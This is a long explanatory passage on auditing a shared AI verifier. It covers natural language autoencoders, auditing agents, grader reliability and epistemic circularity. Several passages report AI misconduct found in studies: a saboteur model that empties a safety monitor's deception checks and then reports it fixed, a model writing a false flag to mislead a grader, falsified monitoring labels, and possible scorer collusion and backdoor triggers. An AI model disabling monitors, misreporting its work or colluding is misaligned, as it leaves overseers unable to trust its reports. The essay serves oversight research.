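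In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes, though in small models trained on synthetic texts in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description, came to depend on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output, the share of coded claims that affected the rebuilt activation fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

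These toy models may be weak evidence about Claude. But Anthropic's tests measured the damage to whole descriptions, and a code for a single detail would hardly lower the total. An audit could also run Dingeto's swap, which would require training another reconstructor.

### Identifying a state and describing it

These error rates all cover claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. But a verbalizer is useful for its claims about the model, such as what the model believes or is trying to do. Training checks these claims only through reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is the wrong check, because a text can be good enough to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

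In their example, a description has two clauses. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Suppose the first clause contains all the information the reconstructor needs. The second can then be kept, removed or replaced by a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the rebuilt activation will be equally good. All three descriptions therefore get the same score, although only the true version of the second clause would help an auditor.

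Usually an extra clause does change the rebuilt activation, and then the score depends on where the wording moves it. Say that the real activation is (0.80, 0.60) and that the reconstructor responds to four versions as follows, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| What follows the clause about "sorry" and "unfortunately" | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.0100 |
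| The model is softening bad news (true) | (0.80, 0.56) | 0.0016 |
| The model is exaggerating bad news (false) | (0.80, 0.57) | 0.0009 |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class (false) | (0.84, 0.50) | 0.0116 |

The score penalises the claim about social class, which is unrelated to the subject. But the claim about exaggerating bad news contains nearly the same words as the true one and gets a similar score, in this case a higher one. An auditor would have to change the state and see whether the model's answers became blunter or milder to tell the two apart.

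This argument concerns what the score can detect, not how common false claims about purpose are. The early training on summaries ties words to their ordinary meanings, and a verbalizer that uses "softening" in the ordinary way may often be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof, and they backed each case study with another method, as with the Russian answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such backing is hardest to get where auditors need it most. For a hidden goal in a deployed model, there may be no training record to find and no known truth to compare with.

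Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying and describing on one publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions identified activations very well. Denamganaï gave the reconstructor two descriptions and checked which one produced an activation closer to the real one. When the alternative described a different conversation, the right description produced the closer activation in all 320 comparisons. Using each description to pick its activation out of 40 succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

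Then another language model altered a single claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered 35 conversations, and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the true rate could be no better than chance. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation 94.9% of the time.

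Some geometry explains the result. The reconstructor's estimate already misses the real activation by about 22°. Changing one word turns the estimate by another 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. For two turns at right angles,

cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives a new error of 22.06°. The 0.06° increase matches what Denamganaï measured for the altered claims. Substituting a description of another conversation added 23.86°, and lightly paraphrasing the original while keeping every claim intact added 1.78°. A true description in new words therefore cost the score about thirty times as much as a false one in the old words.

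The experiment may exaggerate the failure because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own description was true, and NLAs confabulate. If the conversation was never about trademarks, changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and the reconstructor should do no better than chance. The altered claims concerned only the content of the conversation. Nobody knows whether the reconstructor would do better or worse on claims about the model's intentions.

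Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for the same model with a false alternative and measuring the effect on the rebuilt activation. Only about 2% of the replacements had a detectable effect. This is a lower bound, since the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activation only about a third as accurately as the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in it. If so, no verbalizer could have read them off correctly, and an accurate description would have been vaguer.

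### Whose knowledge the description contains

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can fill in details missing from the activation from its own knowledge. An auditor wants what researchers call privileged information, which the auditor can get by inspecting the audited model's internals but not by reading its input or asking it questions. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide any.

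One study tested two older methods on models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, as an oracle does. A common test for such methods is to ask for a country's currency or an athlete's sport, given activations from a model that has read the name. On six such tasks with Llama 3.1, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. Llama was also right 64% of the time when it read the text and the question. The test therefore can't show that a method uses anything in the activations beyond the name.

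For a harder test, the researchers made up people with fictional countries, foods and sports, and trained the audited model on their biographies. A verbalizer without this training could get the answers only from the activations. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

The researchers then trained the verbalizer on invented biographies as well, and it began to give correct answers. But it also did so when given activations from a model that had not been trained on the biographies. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT was right about 24% of the time when the audited model had been trained on them and 27% when it hadn't. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the verbalizer seems to have identified the person from the activations and supplied the other facts from its own training. However, a simple classifier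 trained on the activations did no better than LIT, so the facts may have been hard to find there.

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs, which Li and colleagues didn't, and their results are more encouraging. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age of bloggers and the period of old books. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that Qwen could not report when asked.

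This information may not have been Qwen's own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries first used to train this verbalizer, which may have learned from them to draw inferences that Qwen doesn't draw. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could get the information without examining any activations.

Bazzani and Mossing's test of motives went less well. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark on one answer and used NLA descriptions to judge whether a wrong answer was due to the mark. Performance stopped improving after 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the NLA design didn't help. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other methods based on activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An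 auditor of the verifier needs to make this kind of prediction, for instance whether the verifier would still have reported compliance if the record had come from the other state.

An NLA's verbalizer is a special case because it starts as a copy of the audited model, so reading its descriptions is close to asking the model to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to expect better reports from the verbalizer than from questioning the model directly. The verbalizer receives a single activation instead of the whole text, so it has less material for drawing new inferences. Training also rewards it for conveying the activation, so it may report honestly even if the audited model would lie. Neither reason has direct experimental support. Šekrst and Geld object to the second, arguing that a verbalizer could convey an activation completely and still be wrong about what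 the activation does.

Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the audited model also makes it harder to tell whether an explanation comes from the activations or from the verbalizer's own weights. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the audited model had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, and its NLA sometimes named the study even though the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. The verbalizer may have decoded this from the activations, but it had also inherited what the audited model learned about the study, because it started with that model's weights. The invented biographies show that an activation may need to contain very little information for a verbalizer to fill in the rest.

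One precaution against circularity is to use a different model as the verbalizer, but this greatly reduced accuracy when Li and colleagues tried it. They had Ministral, a model from another company, read Llama's activations with LIT. When Ministral replaced Llama as the verbalizer, accuracy fell from 79% to zero on currencies and from 84% to 20% on athletes' sports. They tested only one layer, and better training might narrow the gap.

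If one state has planted a code phrase in the AI verifier, a verbalizer built from a copy of the verifier contains the same code phrase and whatever training protects it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model may be unable to put the trigger of such a backdoor into words even when other methods can detect it. A verbalizer built from an unrelated model wouldn't contain the code phrase, but it might fail to read the activations that the phrase produces.

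A workable compromise might be to build the verbalizer from a version of the model saved before the suspected tampering, provided that both states trust that version. Anthropic's NLAs seem to work on other versions of the model they were built from, though the researchers haven't studied this carefully.

### Proposed remedies

The least demanding proposal changes only how auditors report the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld would put the identification of a state and the explanation of its purpose in separate fields, and mark each claim about purpose as a hypothesis until it has passed a test on the model itself. They would also publish the error rate for checkable claims next to the description and treat it as a minimum for the claims that nobody can check. The actual error rate for those claims could be lower, but publishing the figure would stop readers from accepting fluent descriptions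 without question.

Another approach is to penalise false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text and reward or penalise the verbalizer accordingly. A short phase of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The only notable drawback was that they became less likely to reveal concepts the researchers had inserted into the model.

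With the penalty applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One source text announced an event held by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty described an academic event, probably at a university. The second description is more accurate, but it would be of little help to someone who needed to know which university.

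The penalty also doesn't cover the claims that matter most to an audit, those about the model's inner state. Opus 4.8 could check statements about the text and what came next, but under its instructions, claims about the inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized. A verbalizer could therefore learn to describe the text accurately and still make up motives. Denamganaï suggests training descriptions to favour true accounts over closely matched false ones, which would remove a weakness in the present loss, but has not tried it. That training would also need claims about inner states that somebody knows to be true or false.

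Dingeto proposes to change the audited model. His method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training, each of which has to read some chosen fact from an activation. The model then trains on

L_total = L_language + w · L_classifiers,

so that it learns to predict text while keeping the chosen facts easy to read. Auditors can afterwards fit fresh classifiers of their own and compare the verbalizer's claims with what these find. A linear classifier has no knowledge of the world to fall back on, and it is simple enough for both states to fit independently.

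In the small synthetic models, this let fresh classifiers recover all the chosen facts and new verbalizers state them correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep their presence readable. Any loss in prediction quality was too small to distinguish from zero. When the verbalizer stated that one of these words was in the text, it was right about 45% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. The classifiers were more reliable than the verbalizer.

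In a test of deliberate deception, an adversary changed one true word in a description to a false one, choosing the change that kept the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a lie. The classifiers still separated true claims from these lies with an AUROC of 0.95, but they did no better than chance in an ordinary model.

The protection covers only facts chosen in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the list. RECAP also has to be part of the model's training, and the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. Two states building a verifier together could require that it be trained with RECAP and that the classifiers stay in place during any further training. They could also list in advance the facts on which a verdict should depend, such as the number of chips in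 a record.

A state that planted a code word would not put it on the list, so the classifiers might confirm that the verifier's activation holds the right number of chips even though the code word determined the verdict. Dingeto found that a model can store a chosen fact without using it. When he replaced the activations that held the facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

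## AI agents that run and grade the audit

An auditor who has feature labels and activation descriptions still has to choose which of the AI verifier's activations to examine, notice odd descriptions, think of experiments that might explain them, and decide when the evidence is good enough to report. This work takes skilled people even longer than writing labels, so researchers have begun to give it to language models too.

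An auditing agent receives a task and a set of tools, which are programs it can run by writing a command. It forms a hypothesis, then repeatedly calls a tool and revises the hypothesis based on the result until it decides to stop and write a report. A grader then scores the report.

The agent can't alter the measurements its tools return, but it decides which measurements to take, how to interpret them and whether to report them. An agent protecting a planted code phrase could keep it hidden by never testing that phrase.

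### An agent on six known circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that people had already explained. The smallest has eight attention heads, which GPT-2 small uses to complete acronyms, and the largest has 64, which LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and had to work out what each component does.

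The agent had three main tools. The logit lens turns an activation from the middle of the model into the next-word predictions the model would make if it stopped there. Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value it has on a different prompt and measures how the model's answer changes. The third tool lists the words an attention head attends to. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, for a total of 6,382 calls. Opus 4.1 then sorted the components into groups with similar descriptions, without running more experiments.

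GPT-5 acted as the judge, comparing each of the agent's descriptions with the published descriptions for the same circuit and picking the best match. The agent got credit if the component it had described belonged to the published group GPT-5 picked. A program separately scored how well the agent's groups overlapped with the published ones, without using GPT-5.

The agent did fairly well on these scores, though it rarely matched the published work completely. A much simpler system did about as well, with Opus 4.1 receiving a fixed batch of results from the same tools and describing each component in a single pass. Letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

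Haklay and colleagues think the scoring is partly to blame, because it doesn't measure how a system reached its answer. The agent tested its ideas on new inputs, which the single-pass system couldn't do, but it earned no credit for this. For instance, the agent tried a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client, to check whether a head that seemed to handle people's names also worked for organisations.

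### Doubtful and memorised answers

The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from a large public corpus and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from work on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and it may fit better there than in general text. But a judge that treats the label as correct will penalise an agent that reports the exceptions.

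A more serious problem is that the agent may already have memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized this circuit. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Opus 4.1 didn't claim to know the published findings but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

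Nothing in the agent's ordinary work would have revealed that it had the answers in memory. It didn't mention that it recognised the Mary-and-John task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and it made mistakes.

To find out whether the agent was using the experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the tool results. They replaced each result with

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result.

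Opus 4.1's accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its success. An agent that was only reciting should have stayed accurate even at α = 1, where the results are pure noise. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still make out the real pattern or because it filled the gaps from memory. The experiment also can't show how much memory helps when the results are clean, since an agent might abandon a remembered answer only when the evidence contradicts it.

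An AI verifier built for a new agreement would have no published circuits for an auditing agent to remember, so the agent's success on famous circuits may overstate how well it would do on the verifier.

### Scoring components by exchanging them

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs neither published answers nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They tried this for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples. They swapped the weights that determine where a head looks (its keys and queries, KQ) separately from the weights that determine what it writes (its values and outputs, OV). The distance between two heads is

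dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap moved the model's next-word probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

The next step is to check whether heads in the same group are close together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

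s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.2. If the distances were the other way round, it would score −0.2, a sign that it belongs in the other group. The average over all heads is the score for the grouping. Haklay and colleagues reported these averages for five of the circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
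| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems found groups that were better than random but mostly worse than the published ones. On four circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74, but on the Pythia circuit the correlation was only 0.03. Since results varied a lot from run to run, auditors could at least use the score to pick the best of several runs.

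The score depends only on how the agent groups the heads, so an agent that correctly grouped all the name movers but described them as heads that attend to verbs would score just as high. The swap may also fail for two heads that do the same job in different layers, because each head's weights suit the activations at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the problems they found.

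### The auditing game with a verbalizer

Auditors of a verifier would have to find a hidden motive, which is harder than explaining a known circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent this harder task. The agent audited a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test audits on it.

The model organism was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained on invented documents about the fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) Some biases were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the model knew it was exploiting documented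 flaws in reward models, not just that it behaved in biased ways.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it hadn't learned about the published paper on this model organism in training. This choice avoids the memory problem that Haklay and colleagues found. In different versions of the game, the agent could talk to the model, inspect sparse autoencoder features, read NLA descriptions, or search the training data.

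Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports success rates for agents that had no access to training data. Agents with the NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that the answer included chocolate, and had the verbalizer describe activations from across the answer. Some of the descriptions mentioned known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

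When agents had access to training data, their results depended heavily on where they looked. Agents that could search only the first stage's documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse, because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped these agents.

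The researchers also had a good idea of where to look inside the model. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer included some of the individual biases but no mention of reward models. Auditors of an AI verifier wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train NLAs for several layers.

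A success rate of 13% could still be useful if auditors ran the agent many times and could tell which reports were correct. Ten independent runs would produce at least one correct report with a probability of 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The grader in the game could identify a correct report because its instructions contained the answer, but nobody has the answer in advance in a real audit.

Besides the audited model, five AI roles contributed to the result:

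| Role | Model | What researchers compared its output with |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the summaries that start the verbalizer's training | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing (it never sees an activation) |
| Explainer (the verbalizer) | Began as a copy of the audited model | The real activation, by way of the reconstructor |
| Reconstructor | Began as a shortened copy of the audited model | The real activation |
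| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The correct answer, by way of the grader |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 reports graded by people |

The agents that run and grade the audit are all Claude models. For the human check on the final scores, two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version of the instructions had undervalued it. The clause seems fair, but it probably also raised the scores of agents with the NLA, the method they were testing. The researchers then froze the instructions and used the grader for every run.

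The researchers tuned the grader on the same 22 reports, so its agreement with people on those reports doesn't show how often it would be right about new ones. Even if it had agreed with people on all 22 of a fresh set, its true error rate could be as high as 12.7% at the 95% confidence level, about the same as the NLA agents' success rate.

Agents without the NLA scored low, so the grader seldom gave them a win by mistake. But reports based on an NLA may quote more text about reward models, which could make a wrong report look right. People could settle this by reading every report that the grader counted as a win. In the same paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked another grader more thoroughly. It judged whether NLA descriptions showed awareness of a test, and agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions.

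### Catching a saboteur

Anthropic tried auditing agents before it had NLAs. In its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the company's real work. It tested whether the audits that Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch one that was sabotaging the company. The agent in these audits studies a model's behaviour and written reasoning, not its activations, but the test still shows what can happen to evidence when an agent summarises it.

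The researchers prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three saboteurs and two benign models. To train the three saboteurs, they collected responses from a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work, deleted the instructions and the secret planning, and used the remaining text. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, scored them and wrote a summary report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

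He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure that each of the three saboteurs was one, and he gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being one. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries for individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The benign variants also misbehaved in various ways, so the saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. A few high scores have little effect on an average. For example, if a typical conversation scores 2 out of 10 and ten of the 2,100 score 9, the average rises by only 0.03.

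Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it had a goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

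Manual reading therefore helped because Bowman looked at individual conversations, whereas the agent had relied on totals. This weakness may be easy to fix, for example by requiring the agent to list the ten worst conversations in its report. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that the agent would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less than the benign variants.

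But Bowman used the agent's scores to decide what to read. If the agent had given the sabotage low scores, he would probably have missed it. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, since nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. A model that made small errors resembling honest mistakes might never produce a conversation that was conclusive on its own. Auditors would have to compare its average performance with what it ought to achieve, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents do this effectively.

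### Claude models that evaluate Claude models

AI companies already rely on this kind of work when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the risk of the model's actions contributing to a catastrophe is very low but not negligible. Other Claude models supplied much of the evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored training environments for signs that they might encourage power-seeking. It also monitored at least a tenth of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Claude models also scored the automated behavioural audit.

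Anthropic acknowledges that this could let the scoring models collude with Opus 4.6 by systematically helping it hide evidence of misalignment. It considers this unlikely, mainly because its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They picked a substantial minority of these at random, by searching for particular strings, or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the scorers had missed and no warning signs of deliberate tampering. This checks the scorers better than Bowman's reading did, because a random sample can include transcripts that the scorers rated low.

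Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts its researchers read. Suppose they read 480 (40 hours at 12 an hour) and had chosen 160 of those at random. If the scorers had missed nothing in the 160, the true share of misses could still be about 1.9%. That result would rule out scorers that routinely cover for Opus 4.6, but not scorers that do so only after a rare trigger. Anthropic expects narrow backdoors, such as those an attacker might create by poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch.

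The reading also did not cover every test. SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, which suggests that a model with a hidden goal would soon get caught if it acted often. At that rate, five independent attempts would all go unnoticed only 0.02% of the time. But a compromised verifier might have to act only once. A model had also graded the transcripts behind the 18% figure, and researchers had reviewed only a handful of them.

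Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Its researchers placed Opus 4.6 in situations where a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. The samples were small, and Opus 4.5 graded most of them, so this evidence against collusion depends on another Claude model's grading. The researchers also checked whether models favoured their own answers when told the answers were theirs. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed essentially no favouritism, and Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount. But a model could grade fairly when it knows the answers are its own and still hide another model's misconduct.

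There are also cases of models misleading the people or programs that check them:

- In the saboteur audit, one of the benign variants gave a clearly false report while it was acting as a monitor.
- *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published in July, includes a case study of frontier models falsifying AI-monitoring labels.
- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against its instructions, then put "No_macro_used=True" in its code. NLA descriptions suggested that it meant to mislead a grader. Those descriptions may be wrong about the motive, but the false statement is there in the code.

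This evidence makes it harder to assume that a model doing the checking will report honestly, though it doesn't show that an audited model and its scorer have ever worked together.

The assessment of Opus 4.6 also included several person-weeks of interpretability work, done partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thinks this work would probably have revealed misaligned goals that were active in many situations, but doesn't expect it to have caught misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers didn't study. A verifier that misbehaves only when it reads "herons" is an example of the latter.

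About two months later, Anthropic was more critical of its own procedures. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, reported errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks for this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. Three days after publication, it corrected the report to say that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. It still judged the overall risk to be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

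Outside review is one way to find such errors sooner. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For the two later reports, Anthropic removed some text from the public versions but planned to show it to selected outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. Reviewers who see a full report can test its reasoning, but to find out whether a Claude grader scored a conversation wrongly, they would also need the conversation.

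In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each assessed the other's models. Two states could do the same with an AI verifier, each using its own agents and graders. If they also exchanged the complete transcripts, people on each side could check a random sample of the other side's grading.

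## When relying on an AI explainer is circular

Suppose the two states complete such an audit and find nothing wrong with the AI verifier. People have rechecked a sample of the work, but most of the evidence is still what AI models said about another AI model. A critic could argue that the states have learned nothing:

1. The states shouldn't rely on the verifier until an audit clears it.
2. The audit's result depends on an explainer's reports, and nothing else checks those reports.
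3. An unchecked report gives people a reason to believe it only if they already have grounds for thinking its source reliable.
4. The states' only grounds for thinking the explainer reliable are the unchecked reports of AI models, possibly including the verifier.
5. So the audit gives the states no reason to rely on the verifier.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the four premises. Premise 1 is reasonable for rivals, even if they think the verifier is probably sound. Premises 2 and 4 describe how an audit works, and are true of some audits but not others. Premise 3 is a general claim about evidence that philosophers disagree about.

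### Sources that confirm themselves

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he will say yes either way. The same mistake is harder to notice when someone makes it in many small steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has a working fuel gauge but no evidence that it works. Each time it reads F, she believes that the tank is full, and so she notes that the gauge was right. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

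In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) supposes that Roxanne tests a gauge with five possible readings for ten days. Ten correct readings would be excellent evidence that the gauge works, because a gauge giving random readings would get all ten right only about once in ten million attempts (5¹⁰). But a broken gauge would also have got a perfect score on Roxanne's test, because she only compared the gauge with itself.

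An audit is circular if an explainer labels a thousand features and the auditors then ask the same explainer whether the labels are right. Roxanne, in Jonathan Vogel's example, makes the same mistake when she concludes that her fuel gauge is accurate because its readings match her beliefs about the tank, which she got from the gauge. She could have avoided it by checking the tank with a dipstick. OpenAI's scoring method avoids it by comparing the activations predicted from each explanation with measured activations.

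*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) describes the same pattern in arguments for trusting our senses. If we check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window by looking, we are using eyesight to test eyesight. A second observer or a camera doesn't help, since somebody still has to see the result. The claim that eyesight is reliable never appears among the argument's premises, so the argument isn't circular in the plainest way. Alston called it epistemically circular because anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on that claim in practice.

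Alston concluded that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify the belief that one is there, without prior proof that eyesight is reliable, then a long record of such beliefs can justify trust in eyesight. This amounts to rejecting premise 3. But Alston conceded that the argument can't persuade people who really doubt their eyesight, since they have no reason to accept its premises. Two states that suspect each other of tampering with the verifier are in the same position.

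Alston's defence fits AI explainers badly in other ways too. He was discussing sources such as perception and memory, which may be impossible to check without using them. Auditors can check many of an explainer's claims against measurements, so they have less excuse for circular reasoning. Alston also counted a source as reliable if it is mostly right in the situations people normally encounter. He set aside artificially arranged situations, which would include a state planting a code phrase in the verifier.

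Other philosophers think an answer like Alston's makes trust too easy to get. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem faces any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, because they could then learn that it is reliable in Roxanne's way. But requiring people to establish a source's reliability first also causes trouble, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They would have to check some of the source's results against a second source, then check the second against a third. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, they would eventually return to one they had already used.

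Michael Bergmann argues that circularity does harm only where there is doubt, so circular support for a source can be harmless if people neither doubt the source nor ought to doubt it. *Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy, 2011) quotes his example of a juror who doubts a witness named Hank but is satisfied when another juror mentions having overheard Hank claim to be trustworthy. Bergmann thinks this reasoning fails because the juror was already questioning Hank's honesty.

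Bondy thinks circular support is never legitimate. Someone with a cold can't tell that milk is fresh from the lack of a sour smell, because sour milk would smell the same to them. Similarly, a crystal ball would have a perfect record if its owner checked its answers only by consulting it again. The two philosophers' disagreement doesn't matter for the AI verifier, because the states do have doubts, and in that case both philosophers would reject an audit that relied only on the explainer's output.

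*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a more lenient view, at least for witnesses who have said a great deal, holding that a critical listener can use their testimony to judge them. Auditors could question an explainer at length in the same way and look for contradictions. This might well expose a confused explainer, but one that consistently left out a single fact would not have to contradict itself.

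The phrase "no-lose epistemology", from the title of Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes Roxanne's method well, since the method could support her gauge but could never have counted against it. Before starting an audit, the states could ask which results would make them reject the verifier. If they can't think of any, there is no point in running the audit. But the possibility of failure isn't enough, because an audit that failed 5% of all verifiers at random could fail any of them without giving any evidence about which ones were bad.

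Premise 3 treats trust as all or nothing. Barnett agrees with its spirit but lets trust come in degrees. Roughly, people should believe a source's statement as strongly as they expected the source to be right:

expected reliability = Σ P(the source is right n% of the time) × n%.

If an explainer is equally likely to be always right or guessing, its expected reliability is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. If it is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, its expected reliability is 50%, so the auditors would do as well by guessing.

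This rule assumes that the source is equally believable whichever answer it gives. An explainer that might be protecting the verifier doesn't meet that condition, because it would call the verifier sound whether or not it is, but would have little reason to invent a fault. Auditors should therefore take an unfavourable report more seriously than a favourable one.

### Loops and chains

The states can doubt an explainer's reports on the verifier for two reasons. The explainer may be the verifier itself, or a copy that has inherited its faults, so the checking forms a loop. Or it may be a different model that nobody has cleared either, so the checking forms a chain.

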